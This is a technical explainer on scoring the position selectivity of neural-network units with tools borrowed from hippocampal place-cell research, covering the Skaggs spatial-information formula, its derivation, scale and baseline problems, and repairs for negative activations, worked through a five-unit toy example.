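# Spatial information, variance-explained and related scores for how position-selective a network unit is

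## How a unit's activations become a map over positions

A neural network is a set of units, each of which outputs one number, its activation, at every time step. Training adjusts the weights, the strengths of the connections between units, until the network does some task well. If the task involves movement, such as steering a simulated agent through a maze, the network often ends up with some position-selective units, whose activations depend on where the agent is. In the clearest case, a unit is active in one patch of floor and inactive everywhere else. Other units may be active in several patches, change gradually in activation from one wall to the opposite one, or have a steady activation that dips in one area.

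Researchers use several scores to measure how strongly a unit's activity depends on position. Spatial information measures this dependence in bits, and eta-squared is the share of the activity's variance explained by position. Sparsity measures how small a part of the space the activity occupies, and coherence measures how smoothly it changes from one spot to the next. Which units rank as most selective often depends on the score, and the numbers used to compute the scores help explain why.

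### Why network researchers use tools made for place cells

Except for eta-squared, a general-purpose statistic, these scores come from recordings of the hippocampus, a brain region that supports navigation and the memory of events. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some neurons in the rat hippocampus fire mainly when the animal is in a particular spot. Neuroscientists call these neurons place cells and the spot a place field, and they have since settled on standard ways to draw and measure place fields.

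People who train networks to navigate usually want to know whether something like a place cell appears. Kanitscheider and Fiete (2016), in *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses*, trained a network with 256 recurrent units (units that feed back into one another, giving the network a memory) to locate a simulated rat from noisy signals about its own motion and occasional contact with the walls. They meant to relate the network's responses to those in the brain. Experimenters have access to every unit in a network and decide where the agent goes, but the comparison only works if they measure the network and the brain in the same way. Wang, Di Tullio and colleagues (2024), in *Time Makes Space*, trained a network to reconstruct complete sensory input from partial and noisy input while an agent wandered through simulated rooms, then analysed its units "in the same way as experimentally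 recorded place cells".

For both neurons and network units, the data also consist of a log of positions and a parallel log of activity. An important difference is that a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero, whereas many network units can output negative numbers.

### The recording, step by step

*REMI* (Wang, Morris and colleagues, 2025) describes a recording from start to finish. The network models the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, and its simulated animal walks around a square arena 100 cm on a side.

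After training, they pause the weight updates so that every recorded activation comes from the same network. The agent then takes 200 batches of 512 five-second random walks. The network still receives partly masked inputs, as it did in training, so the recording captures its behaviour under the conditions it learned in. At every time step, they log the agent's position and the activity of every hidden unit.

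The next step is to divide the space into position bins. In *REMI* these are squares of 1 cm, which makes 10,000 of them. Each bin $i$ then gets two numbers. The occupancy is the share of all recorded time steps that fall in the bin,

$$p_i = \frac{N_i}{N},$$

where $N_i$ is the number of steps the agent spent in bin $i$ and $N$ is the number of steps in the whole recording. The mean activation is the sum of the unit's activations $a_t$ over those steps, divided by their number:

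$$m_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{t \,\text{in bin}\, i} a_t.$$

The occupancies are the same for all units, because they describe only where the agent went. Each unit has its own mean activations, which form its activation map when arranged in the same layout as the bins. Neuroscientists call this a rate map.

A location in *REMI* received about 1,008 visits on average, with a standard deviation of 268. That fits five-second walks at the model's time step of 0.05 seconds, or 100 steps per walk. The paper also gives a figure of 250 steps per walk, but that would mean about 2,560 visits per location, so the 250 is presumably a slip. A location without visits gets no value, because a zero would count as silence and the unit's activity there is unknown. For scoring, Wang and colleagues regroup the map into 25 larger bins, each 20 cm on a side, and the bin size affects the scores.

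The original neuroscience method is nearly the same, but it has less data to work with. *Hippocampal representation during collective spatial behaviour in bats* divided the room, seen from above, into 15 cm squares. For each square, it counted the spikes, the brief electrical pulses that a neuron emits when it fires, and measured the time the bat had spent there. It then smoothed both maps and divided the spike map by the time map, which gives spikes per second instead of activation per step. The paper also discarded squares in which the bat had spent less than 200 milliseconds, unless a valid square lay next to them. Such a rule is useful because a single spike during a 50-millisecond visit works out at 20 spikes per second, which looks like a strong response but may be due to chance. With a network, the agent can walk for as long as one likes, and a thousand visits per location mostly remove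 the problem. This is perhaps the largest practical difference between a network and an animal.

Anyone recording a network also has to choose which value to log for each unit. Many units sum their inputs and then apply a function that replaces negative values with zero. In *Time Makes Space*, Wang and colleagues log the value after that function. The formula in *REMI* averages the hidden state, which is the value before the function is applied. The same unit can therefore have a map with or without negative entries, depending on a choice that may appear only in the code.

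Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, build their maps during training instead of freezing the weights for a separate test. They point out that experimenters record animals while the animals are actively exploring. At each training update they round the agent's coordinates to the nearest bin, average each unit's activation over the visits to that bin, and blend the result into a running map, with a weight of 0.995 on the old value and 0.005 on the new one. Bins that the agent did not visit keep their old values. The running map has an effective memory of about 200 updates, so it averages over about 200 slightly different networks. If a unit's field moves during that stretch, the map can contain a smear that no single version of the network produced. This probably matters little late in training, when the weights change slowly, but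 it could matter a lot early on, and freezing the weights avoids the problem.

### What averaging removes and what it mixes in

*Time Makes Space* records activations in 20-minute trials, repeated 20 times, so that the effects of noise and random masking average out. This is sensible for getting a clean picture of the field, but less so for measuring how much a single activation reveals about position, because averaging removes variation that is present whenever the network runs.

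Take a unit that outputs 8 on every visit to some bin, and another that outputs 32 on one visit in four and 0 on the other three. Both have a mean activation of 8 in that bin, and their maps are identical there. What separates them is the variance inside the bin,

$$v_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{t \,\text{in bin}\, i} (a_t - m_i)^2,$$

which is 0 for the steady unit and 192 for the erratic one. Nobody can recover this number from the activation map. Either the researcher computes it from the original log or it is lost.

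Part of the variance inside a bin is noise. Part may reflect position, if the bin is large and the unit's activation changes across it. The rest comes from other things that affect the activation, such as the direction the agent faces, what it sees, or what happened a few steps ago. These other influences can shift the bin means as well as add variance within bins.

Suppose an agent always crosses the left half of a corridor facing east and the right half facing west. A unit that outputs 5 when the agent faces east and 0 when it faces west, regardless of position, will have a map with 5 in every left-hand bin and 0 in every right-hand bin. Its output does not vary within any bin, so it appears perfectly position-selective. If the agent had faced both ways equally often in every bin, the same unit would have had a flat map at 2.5, and all of its variation would have been within the bins.

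Experimenters who work with animals also face this problem. *Differences in firing patterns along the dorsal-intermediate hippocampal axis*, a study of rats running a fixed route, analysed the maps separately for the two running directions, because place cells can respond differently in each. It also excluded periods when the rat was moving at less than 6 cm per second.

Training also encourages agents to form habits. Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025), in *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, trained an agent to reach an invisible reward in a simulated maze using a first-person view. They plotted its occupancy and average heading at six stages of training. By the later stages, the agent tended to go to the lower right corner and then to the reward, wherever it started. So it spent its time unevenly, and in much of the maze it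 usually faced the same way. Because its view depended on heading as well as position, a map of its units' activations cannot by itself separate the effects of the two.

The same network is also designed to carry recent history. Each of 16 visual features feeds a chain of 71 units, and an incoming signal moves one unit down the chain at every step. A unit near the end therefore outputs something that the agent saw more than sixty steps earlier. Its activation map peaks wherever the agent tends to be sixty steps after that sight, and only because the agent keeps to similar routes. Lin and colleagues likewise note that activity late in a chain stays informative only if the agent's behaviour settles onto consistent paths. They also found that fields get broader further down the chain, as one would expect if small differences between routes add up over time.

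One way to check for such mixing is to map the same units twice in the same environment, on different trajectories. Kanitscheider and Fiete did this, and the fields came out in the same places. They also found that the units depended weakly or not at all on head direction, although every unit received it as an input. Random walks such as those in *REMI* reduce the mixing, because the agent passes through most places in many directions, but they don't remove it entirely. The agent in *REMI* turns away as it approaches a wall, so the distribution of its headings is probably different near the edge of the arena than in the middle.

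### Five units to compare

In a small made-up example, the space is a row of four bins, and the agent visits them equally often, so each has an occupancy of one quarter. The table below lists the mean activations of five units in each bin. The last column is the variance inside a bin, averaged over the four bins.

| Unit | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Average within-bin variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
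| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1/12 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.3125 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | −3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unit 1 is the erratic unit from above. Its map looks like a textbook place field because the unit is active only in bin 1, but it outputs 32 on a quarter of the visits there and 0 on the rest. Its variance is 192 in bin 1 and 0 in the other three bins, which gives the average of 48.

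Unit 2 is active everywhere, at a baseline of about 10, and its activation is higher by 2 in bin 1. This rise is small compared with the baseline but very reliable, because a variance of 1/12 means that activations typically differ from their bin's mean by only about 0.3.

Unit 3 has no field. Its mean activation rises by 1 from each bin to the next, with a typical spread of a little over 0.5 around each mean. It is the only one of the five units with a different mean in every bin.

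Unit 4 has two separate fields of equal height, in bins 1 and 3, so its mean activation cannot be used to tell them apart. Its spread of 2 is half the height of the fields, so the unit is only moderately dependable.

Unit 5's activation is 1 in three of the bins and drops to −3 in bin 1, which distinguishes that bin. The drop makes the unit's mean activation negative, which is impossible for a firing rate.

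Which of the five units is the most position-selective depends on what we want to learn from its activation. Someone with place cells in mind will pick unit 1, with good reason, because the agent is always in bin 1 when the unit is active. But unit 1 is inactive on most visits to bin 1, so we learn little when it is inactive. Unit 2 is much better for deciding from a single activation whether the agent is in bin 1, even though it looks almost flat next to unit 1 on a shared colour scale. Unit 3, which few people would call a place cell, seems the best choice for finding out which of the four bins the agent is in.

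## Spatial information: the Skaggs formula in bits

In 1992, Skaggs, McNaughton and colleagues published a short formula for how much a neuron's firing reveals about an animal's position, in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Deciphering the Hippocampal Code*. They introduced it with a rat wandering at random over a circular platform. Suppose a neuron fires at a steady rate anywhere on the left half and never on the right, and the rat spends half its time on each side. When the neuron fires, the rat must be on the left. This halves the space the rat could be in, so each spike carries one bit of information. A spike from a second neuron that fires only in the southwest quarter halves the space twice, so it carries two bits. If that neuron also fires occasionally elsewhere, each spike carries slightly less than two bits, because the rat might not be in the southwest quarter.

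Suppose the first neuron fires 10 times per second on the left, which makes 5 spikes per second overall. At one bit per spike, that is 5 bits per second. This is the rate at the very start, before spikes begin to repeat one another. A full second of spikes can yield at most one bit, because the neuron can reveal only which half the rat is in, and the first spike settles that. Skaggs and colleagues give the figure for 20 milliseconds as very nearly 0.1 bits. If the spikes arrive at random, the exact value is 0.097 bits, and after a full second it is just under 1 bit, provided the rat stays on one side.

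### The formula and its two forms

With $p_i$ for the occupancy of bin $i$ and $m_i$ for the mean activation there, the overall mean activation is

$$\bar m = \sum_i p_i\, m_i,$$

and the Skaggs formula is

$$I_{\text{step}} = \sum_i p_i\, m_i \log_2 \frac{m_i}{\bar m}.$$

For a neuron, $m_i$ is in spikes per second and the result is in bits per second. For a network unit, $m_i$ is in activation per time step, so the result is in bits per step. Dividing by the overall mean gives the second form,

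$$I_{\text{act}} = \frac{I_{\text{step}}}{\bar m} = \sum_i p_i\, \frac{m_i}{\bar m} \log_2 \frac{m_i}{\bar m},$$

which is in bits per spike for a neuron and bits per activation for a unit. Bins where the unit is more active than average add to the sum, and bins where it is less active subtract from it. As long as no activation is negative, the total cannot fall below zero, and it is zero only when the map is flat.

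Skaggs and colleagues applied the formula to what they called an especially nice place cell in the CA1 region of the hippocampus. They recorded it for 29 minutes while a rat looked for food pellets in a cylinder 76 cm across. The cell fired 1.319 times per second on average and conveyed 2.40 bits per second about location, or 1.82 bits per spike. Each spike conveyed slightly less information on average than one from the neuron in the southwest-quarter example.

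Nothing in the formula is specific to position, so they also computed it for other variables.

| Variable | Bits per second | Bits per spike |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 2.40 | 1.82 |
| Head direction | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Running speed | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Location and head direction | 2.53 | 1.92 |
| Location and running speed | 2.36 | 1.79 |

The last row can't be quite right, because knowing the speed as well as the location cannot reduce the information. The estimates must therefore be off by a few hundredths of a bit. Skaggs and colleagues attributed the small gain from adding head direction to the same kind of error and concluded that the cell had no detectable preference for a direction. The 0.48 bits for head direction alone presumably arise because the rat tended to face certain ways in certain places. Comparing the joint score with the separate ones is a useful way to look for this mixing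 of heading and position, which the previous section described.

Bits per spike measure how specific a neuron is, regardless of how often it fires. Bits per second also increase with firing rate, which makes sense if the aim is to measure how much information reaches the cells downstream. Skaggs and colleagues estimated that an average neuron in CA3, the area that supplies most of CA1's input, conveys about 0.1 bits per second about position. A CA1 neuron with some 10,000 such inputs would receive 1,000 bits per second, so 5 to 10 milliseconds would be enough for a moderately precise estimate of location. This sum counts all of each input's information as new, but inputs with overlapping fields would carry some of the same information.

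They also compared a cylinder that had visual landmarks on its walls to one with a transparent wall and landmarks farther away. With the nearby landmarks, the average information per second was almost 50% higher. Among cells with place fields, the information per spike was also significantly higher, which means that the fields were more compact and the increase didn't come only from more firing.

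Some studies report both forms, as *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* does for mice on a linear track.

### Where the formula comes from

The formula is an approximation to mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Here one variable is the bin the animal is in. The other, $S$, is 1 if the neuron fires during a short interval $\Delta t$ and 0 if it does not. Their mutual information is

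$$I = \sum_i p_i \sum_{s \in \{0,1\}} P(s \mid i) \log_2 \frac{P(s \mid i)}{P(s)}.$$

This is where the short interval comes in. If $\Delta t$ is small enough, two spikes in one interval are so unlikely that we can ignore them, and the probability of a spike is the rate times the length of the interval:

$$P(1 \mid i) = m_i \Delta t, \qquad P(1) = \bar m \Delta t.$$

The terms with a spike then add up to

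$$\Delta t \sum_i p_i\, m_i \log_2 \frac{m_i}{\bar m},$$

which is already the Skaggs formula times the interval. The terms without a spike are

$$\sum_i p_i\,(1 - m_i \Delta t) \log_2 \frac{1 - m_i \Delta t}{1 - \bar m \Delta t}.$$

For small $x$, the natural logarithm of $1 - x$ is close to $-x$, so this is approximately

$$\frac{\Delta t}{\ln 2} \sum_i p_i\,(\bar m - m_i) = 0,$$

because the occupancy-weighted average of the $m_i$ is $\bar m$. Something does remain, but it is proportional to $\Delta t^2$. Halving the interval cuts it to a quarter while the spike terms only halve, so in a very short interval silence contributes practically nothing. Dividing by $\Delta t$ gives the information per unit of time.

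Climer and Dombeck (2021), in *Information Theoretic Approaches to Deciphering the Neural Code with Functional Fluorescence Imaging*, give a similar derivation and point out two further assumptions. One is that the time samples are independent of each other. The other is that the neuron fires as a Poisson process, in which the chance of a spike at any moment depends only on the current rate and not on when the last spike occurred. They use the Poisson assumption to replace the spike probability with rate times interval. For a single interval, this step only requires the spike probability to be proportional to the interval's length. The Poisson assumption matters more when we add up many intervals, or count several spikes, as if each spike were independent of the others.

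Single-spike information treats every spike as independent of the others once the stimulus is known. Real neurons break this assumption, for example by firing in bursts. *The Equivalence of Information-Theoretic and Likelihood-Based Methods for Neural Dimensionality Reduction* distinguishes single-spike information from the information in the actual spike counts. The two can differ when the counts do not follow Poisson statistics.

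The formula also assumes that occupancies and rates stay constant throughout the recording. Freezing a network's weights prevents learning from changing the units' responses, but the agent's habits can still make a recording uneven over time.

### What bits per activation measure

The second form has a simple interpretation. Add up all of a unit's activation over the recording and ask what share of the total falls in bin $i$. That share is

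$$q_i = \frac{p_i\, m_i}{\bar m}.$$

Since $m_i/\bar m$ is the same as $q_i/p_i$, the formula becomes

$$I_{\text{act}} = \sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Here it compares the distribution of activation across bins with the distribution of the agent's time. If the unit's total activation in each bin is proportional to the time spent there, the two distributions are the same and the score is zero. If all the activation falls in a single bin, the score is $\log_2(1/p_i)$ for that bin, which is higher when the agent spends less time there.

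For a neuron, $q_i$ is also the probability that the animal is in bin $i$ given that a spike has just occurred, so the divergence is how much an observer learns about the animal's position from one spike. A network unit does not spike, but comparing the two distributions still makes sense.

Unit 1 from the previous section has all of its activation in one of four equally visited bins, so it scores $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, the same as the neuron with the southwest quarter. Unit 4 spreads its activation evenly over two bins and scores 1 bit. Unit 3, with means of 1, 2, 3 and 4, has shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. These are not very far from a quarter each, so it scores 0.154 bits. Unit 2's largest share is 12/42, or about 0.286, and it scores only 0.005 bits. Unit 5 has an overall mean of zero and a negative activation in bin 1, so its score is undefined.

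These scores describe single units, so a low average doesn't mean that the network lacks information about position. Skaggs and colleagues noted that a highly distributed code, to which many cells contribute, has little information per spike. In *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder*, Amil, Freire and Verschure (2024) trained networks to compress and reconstruct images from a virtual arena, with or without an extra pressure towards sparse activity. Units in the sparse networks mostly had one or two place fields and scored significantly higher on spatial information. But a linear decoder, which estimates position from a weighted sum of all the units' activations, extracted as much positional information from the dense networks as from the sparse ones.

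### When the map is nearly flat

Many units in a network are active everywhere and vary only a little with position. For these, the formula reduces to something simpler. Write each bin's mean as the overall mean plus a relative deviation,

$$m_i = \bar m\,(1 + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \sum_i p_i\, \varepsilon_i = 0.$$

For small deviations, $(1+\varepsilon)\ln(1+\varepsilon)$ is approximately $\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2/2$. The first term averages to zero over the bins, which leaves

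$$I_{\text{act}} \approx \frac{1}{2 \ln 2} \sum_i p_i\, \varepsilon_i^2 = \frac{B}{2 \ln 2 \; \bar m^2}, \qquad B = \sum_i p_i\,(m_i - \bar m)^2.$$

$B$ is the between-bin variance, the spread of the bin means around the overall mean. For a nearly flat map, bits per activation are about 0.72 times $B$ divided by the squared mean. Doubling the height of a small bump quadruples the score, and doubling the mean without changing the bump cuts it to about a quarter.

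| Unit | Mean activation | Between-bin variance | Bits per activation | Small-modulation estimate | Bits per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 2.16 | 4 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 0.75 | 0.0048 | 0.0049 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.384 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.72 | 2 |

The estimate is within about 3% for unit 2 and about 6% for unit 3. There is no reason to expect it to work for units 1 and 4, which are silent in some bins, but it is still roughly right for them.

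It also explains why unit 2 scores so low. Its between-bin variance is 60% of unit 3's, but its squared mean is almost 18 times as large, so most of the gap between the two scores comes from the baseline.

### What a bit means when activations are continuous

In the table, unit 1 scores 4 bits per step. With four equally visited bins, knowing the agent's exact position gives 2 bits. No unit can reveal more than that in one step, so the score cannot be information in the usual sense.

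The short-interval assumption fails here. In the derivation, $m_i \Delta t$ was the probability of a spike and had to be far below 1. Unit 1's mean activation in bin 1 is 8, which cannot be a probability. If we instead treat it as an expected count of eight imaginary spikes, the later spikes mostly repeat the information in the first, as they did for the rat on the platform.

The formula treats the unit's activation as a Poisson spike rate, so it assumes a noise variance equal to the mean instead of using the unit's measured variance. A signal with variance $B$ in much larger Gaussian noise with variance $W$ carries approximately $B/(2 \ln 2\; W)$ bits per sample. For a nearly flat map, the formula gives $B/(2 \ln 2\; \bar m)$ bits per step, with the mean activation $\bar m$ in place of the noise variance $W$.

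For unit 2, that means an assumed noise variance of about 10.5, which is 126 times the measured within-bin variance of 1/12. For unit 1, the assumed variance is too low. A Poisson count with a mean of 8 has a variance of 8, but the unit's variance in bin 1 is 192. A steady unit with the same map would get the same score in either form.

A third difficulty is that activations have no natural scale. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by a constant $c$ also multiplies $m_i$ and $\bar m$ by $c$. The ratio inside the logarithm stays the same, so bits per step are multiplied by $c$ and bits per activation do not change. In many networks this rescaling has no effect on behaviour. Suppose a unit sums its inputs and replaces negative values with zero. If we multiply its incoming weights and bias (a constant added to the sum) by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100, every other unit receives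 the same input as before. Doing this to unit 2 raises its score from 0.05 to 5 bits per step, which is higher than unit 1's.

### The 10,000 simulated neurons

Neuroscientists ran into the problem of scale when they began to record neurons with a microscope instead of electrodes. In calcium imaging, neurons carry a molecule that lights up when they fire. The recorded signal is a continuous brightness, usually expressed as the fractional change from a resting level. Each spike adds a flash that rises quickly and then fades, so the signal is a blurred version of the spikes, measured in different units. Researchers had started to put these brightness values straight into the Skaggs formula, and Climer and Dombeck wanted to know what results it gave.

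They simulated 10,000 neurons, each with a firing map along a track, shaped to contain a chosen amount of information, up to 6 bits per spike and 24 bits per second. For realistic movement, they used recordings of mice running along a 3-metre virtual track, which they divided into 60 bins. They drew spikes at random from each map as the mouse moved, replaced each spike with the fluorescence response of GCaMP6f, a common calcium indicator, and added noise. They could then compare each score with the amount of information they had put in.

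Both forms of the formula worked well on the spikes themselves. On the brightness signal, bits per second came out 96% too low on average. Neurons with true values of 3, 15 and 23 bits per second scored 0.13, 0.47 and 1.1. But the score was close to proportional to the true value, with a slope of 0.039, as expected from the argument about scale. A curved fit was no better.

The 96% underestimate therefore comes mostly from the choice of units and does not mean that the information was missing. A brighter indicator gives a larger constant. Writing the brightness changes as percentages instead of fractions would multiply the constant by 100 and turn the underestimate into a nearly fourfold overestimate.

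The constant cancels in the per-spike form, and in the simulations the height of the flash had no detectable effect on the score. But the blur remains, because the light fades slowly and some of the brightness from one bin spills into the next ones along the track. This makes a field look wider than it is. The average error stayed below 5% for neurons with up to 1.8 bits per spike and below 10% up to 3.0 bits. Above 3 bits, the scores were about 22.5% too low on average, because blur affects narrow fields most. Longer recordings did not reduce the error. With a flash as long as that of GCaMP6s, a slower indicator, the scores were about 31% too low on average.

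Climer and Dombeck tried a popular algorithm that estimates the spikes from the brightness, and on balance it made these errors worse. Its output is also in arbitrary units, so bits per second were again far off. For neurons below 3 bits per spike, the per-spike score was 0.56 bits too high on average, compared with 0.06 bits too low when they used the brightness directly.

This test is somewhat circular, as Climer and Dombeck acknowledge. They defined the true information with the Skaggs formula and generated the spikes with a Poisson process, so the simulation checks whether the Skaggs value of the underlying spikes can be recovered from a continuous signal. They repeated the comparison with real spikes from rats, which need not be Poisson, and found largely the same errors, which is reassuring for calcium imaging. But most artificial networks have no spikes underlying their activations,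 so there is no true value to recover.

### Four guidelines, and what they become for a network

Climer and Dombeck end with four guidelines. If the constant is known and similar across neurons, researchers can divide by it to recover bits per second. If it is similar but unknown, they can still compare neurons by the ratio of their scores or sort them into groups. If it differs between neurons, or nobody has measured it, they should compare a neuron only with itself, for instance across two tasks. For bits per spike, they should compare the bin size with the distance over which the signal blurs, and trust values below about 3 bits the most.

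The first guideline has no counterpart in a network without spikes, but the others carry over quite well. With frozen weights, a unit's scale cannot change between two environments, so the ratio of its two scores in bits per step is meaningful. Comparing different units in bits per step is safe only if something in the network gives them a common scale.

The blur matters for networks with memory, because their units also respond to what happened a moment ago. In *Time Makes Space*, Wang and colleagues use units whose activity fades with a time constant of 500 milliseconds. Their agent moves at about 5 cm per second, so it covers 2.5 cm in that time, which is negligible next to the 30 cm scoring bins. The mice on the virtual track ran at about 19 cm per second, so they covered nearly 3 cm, over half of a 5 cm bin, while the GCaMP6f flash faded by half.

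Climer and Dombeck found some evidence in real recordings that the choice of form matters. They imaged 964 active CA1 neurons in mice, divided them into thirds by each score, and estimated the mouse's position from each third separately. With bits per second, the average error fell from 21.9% of the track for the lowest third to 13.2% for the middle third and 9.0% for the highest. With bits per spike, the error was similar for the lowest and middle thirds, at 17.6% and 17.8%, and lower only for the highest, at 10.4%. The difference may arise because a neuron that rarely fires can be very specific and still be of little help most of the time. But the ranking by bits per second assumes that all the neurons had similar constants, which Climer and Dombeck assumed only for illustration.

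### How network papers define the score

Lin and colleagues use the first form given above for their maze agent and call it "bits per step". They describe it as the average reduction in uncertainty about position that each step provides. That description would be right if a unit's activation were the small probability of an event, but it fails for larger activations, as unit 1 shows.

The scale also affects which of Lin and colleagues' comparisons are safe. They report that spatial information along the chains of units that carry recent history is higher around 16 steps after the input and lower later on. Each incoming signal enters the first eight units of a chain at once, so from the eighth unit onwards all units output nearly the same signal at different delays. These units share a scale, so comparing them is fair. They also report that the score increases from one layer of the network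 to the next, up to the first layer of the decoder, which turns the chains' activity into actions. Different layers can have very different activation levels, so part of that increase could be a change of scale. Measuring the score in bits per activation would settle whether it is.

Wang and colleagues use the second form in *Time Makes Space*, so their scores don't depend on the scale of the units' activations. Both groups must handle silent bins, which are common in networks that replace negative values with zero. The logarithm of zero is undefined, but $x \log x$ approaches zero as $x$ does, so a silent bin should contribute nothing to the sum. Lin and colleagues leave out silent bins for this reason. Wang and colleagues also leave them out of the sum but state that they include them in the mean, which is essential. Without the three silent bins, unit 1's mean would be 8, the same as its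 activation in bin 1, so the logarithm would be zero and the most selective of the five units would score 0 bits.

Wang and colleagues describe the mean as the average firing rate across bins. If that is a plain average, it equals the occupancy-weighted mean only when the agent spends equal time in every bin. Suppose an agent spends 90% of its time in a bin where a unit's mean activation is 1 and 10% in a bin where it is 3. The weighted mean is 1.2 and the score is 0.13 bits per activation. With the plain average of 2, the same formula gives −0.36 bits, which makes no sense as an amount of information. The difference is probably small for an agent on a random walk, but it could be large for one that spends much more time in some bins than in others.

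The cut-offs in these papers are harder to explain. In *Time Makes Space*, a unit counts as a place unit if its score exceeds 5, and about 80% of the active units pass. Yet in a 100 cm room with even occupancy, a unit active in a single 30 cm square would score only about 3.5 bits. In *REMI*, Wang and colleagues set the cut-off at 20, although a unit active in just one of the 25 bins would score 4.6. The papers' scores must come from a somewhat different calculation. One possible clue is that *Time Makes Space* describes the weight $p_m$ as the probability of the cell firing, where the standard formula uses occupancy. Taken literally, this would make the share of activation $q_i$ the weight. Unit 1's score would then rise from 2 to 8, and scores above both cut-offs would be possible. Comparisons within *Time Makes Space*, such as the finding that place units score many times higher than the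 network's inputs, are safer than applying its cut-off of 5 to another network.

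## What negative activations and baselines do to spatial information

Skaggs and colleagues devised their formula for firing rates, which cannot be negative, but many network units can have negative activations. A tanh unit applies the hyperbolic tangent to its summed input, which gives an output between −1 and 1. An LSTM (long short-term memory) unit, common in navigation networks, multiplies a tanh output by a gate between 0 and 1, so its activations lie in the same range. GELU, a smooth function that many language models use, falls slightly below zero for moderately negative inputs, with a minimum of about −0.17. The residual stream of a transformer is a running total to which each layer adds its output, and each of its coordinates can take any positive or negative value.

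### How the formula fails

Unit 5, with bin means of −3, 1, 1 and 1, has an overall mean of zero, so the formula divides by zero in every bin. If the three higher bins were at 1.1 instead, the overall mean would be 0.075 and the ratio in bin 1 would be −40, which has no logarithm. Numerical software often returns a "not a number" marker here. A script that skips these markers when it adds up the bins would give a total of 42.6 bits from the other three, even though identifying which of four bins the agent is in takes only 2 bits.

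If the three bins were at 0.9, the overall mean would be −0.075. The ratio in bin 1 would then be +40 and the other three ratios would be negative, so the same script would report 53.2 bits, all from bin 1. The shift of 0.2 in three of the bins reverses which bins contribute to the score, and neither score is meaningful.

Under the previous section's interpretation, bits per activation compares each bin's share of the activation with its share of the agent's time. When the other three bins are at 1.1, bin 1's share of the activation is −10 and theirs are 3.67 each. These shares add up to 1, but they are not a probability distribution, so comparing them with the shares of time is no longer meaningful.

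### Repairs, and what each treats as silence

There are several ways to make unit 5's map nonnegative. Each requires a decision about which activation level counts as silence.

| Repair | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Level treated as silent | Bits per activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectify (set negative values to zero) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Zero and everything below | 0.415 |
| Subtract the minimum | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | The lowest bin mean | 0.415 |
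| Rescale to 0–1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | The lowest bin mean | 0.415 |
| Take absolute values | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Exactly zero | 0.21 |
| Score the positive part | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Zero and everything below | 0.415 |
| Score the negative part | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Zero and everything above | 2 |
| Flip the sign, then subtract the minimum | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The highest bin mean | 2 |

Rectifying suits GELU units fairly well because their output is almost zero for strongly negative inputs and never falls far below zero. Rectifying a tanh unit discards half of its range. A unit with means of −4, −1, −1 and −1 distinguishes bin 1 from the others by a wide margin, but its rectified map is zero everywhere, so it has no score.

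The score also depends on whether the researcher rectifies the individual activations or the finished map. Suppose a unit has means of 1, −1, −1 and −1 in four bins, and its activation is always 3 above or 3 below the bin's mean, equally often. Its rectified map is 1, 0, 0, 0 and scores 2 bits. But the activations in bin 1 are 4 and −2, which average 2 after rectification, and those in the other bins are 2 and −4, which average 1. Rectifying the activations first therefore gives a map of 2, 1, 1, 1, which scores 0.08 bits. This order seems easier to defend, because another unit could receive the rectified activations, while no part of the network receives the map. *REMI*'s formula for the map averages values from before the units' activation function, so a researcher who rectified that map would be using it in place of a map of rectified activations.

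Subtracting the minimum gives every unit a silent bin, even if the unit was active in every bin. Unit 2's means of 12, 10, 10 and 10 become 2, 0, 0 and 0, and its score rises from 0.005 to 2 bits. A unit with means of 10.01, 10, 10 and 10 also gets 2 bits, although the 0.01 difference could easily be sampling noise.

Some researchers might subtract the lowest single activation instead of the lowest bin mean. If unit 5's activations always lie 1 above or below their bin's mean, the lowest is −4. The shifted map is then 1, 5, 5, 5, which scores 0.18 bits instead of 0.415. One stray activation of −9 in a long recording would hardly change the bin means, but it would lower the score to 0.03 bits. This version therefore depends on the most extreme value in the log, which is usually the least reliable.

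Rescaling to 0–1 subtracts the minimum and then divides by the range. The division cancels in bits per activation, so that score is the same as after subtraction alone. The division does change bits per step, where unit 5 scores 1.25 after subtraction alone and 0.31 after rescaling. Rescaling helps with arbitrary scale by giving all units a common range, but it still gives each one a silent bin.

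Absolute values make sense if activity means distance from zero. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), which presents a way to visualise networks that process text, treats a unit with a larger absolute value as more activated or as storing more information. But it also sums positive and negative values separately, because they usually differ in meaning. For instance, a unit that signals positive sentiment with a positive value will very likely signal negative sentiment with a negative one.

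That example is a good argument against using absolute values for a map over positions. A unit that outputs −1 throughout the left half of a room and 1 throughout the right half distinguishes the halves perfectly, but its absolute values are 1 everywhere and score zero. Scoring the positive and negative parts separately gives 1 bit for each, which describes the unit better. But every unit then has two scores, so anyone who wants to rank the units has to choose how to combine them instead of choosing a silent level. Taking the larger score would give unit 5 2 bits, while averaging would give it 1.21.

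### The sign of a unit is often arbitrary

Unit 5 scores 0.415 bits if we subtract the minimum and 2 bits if we flip its sign first. This difference matters because the sign is arbitrary for many units.

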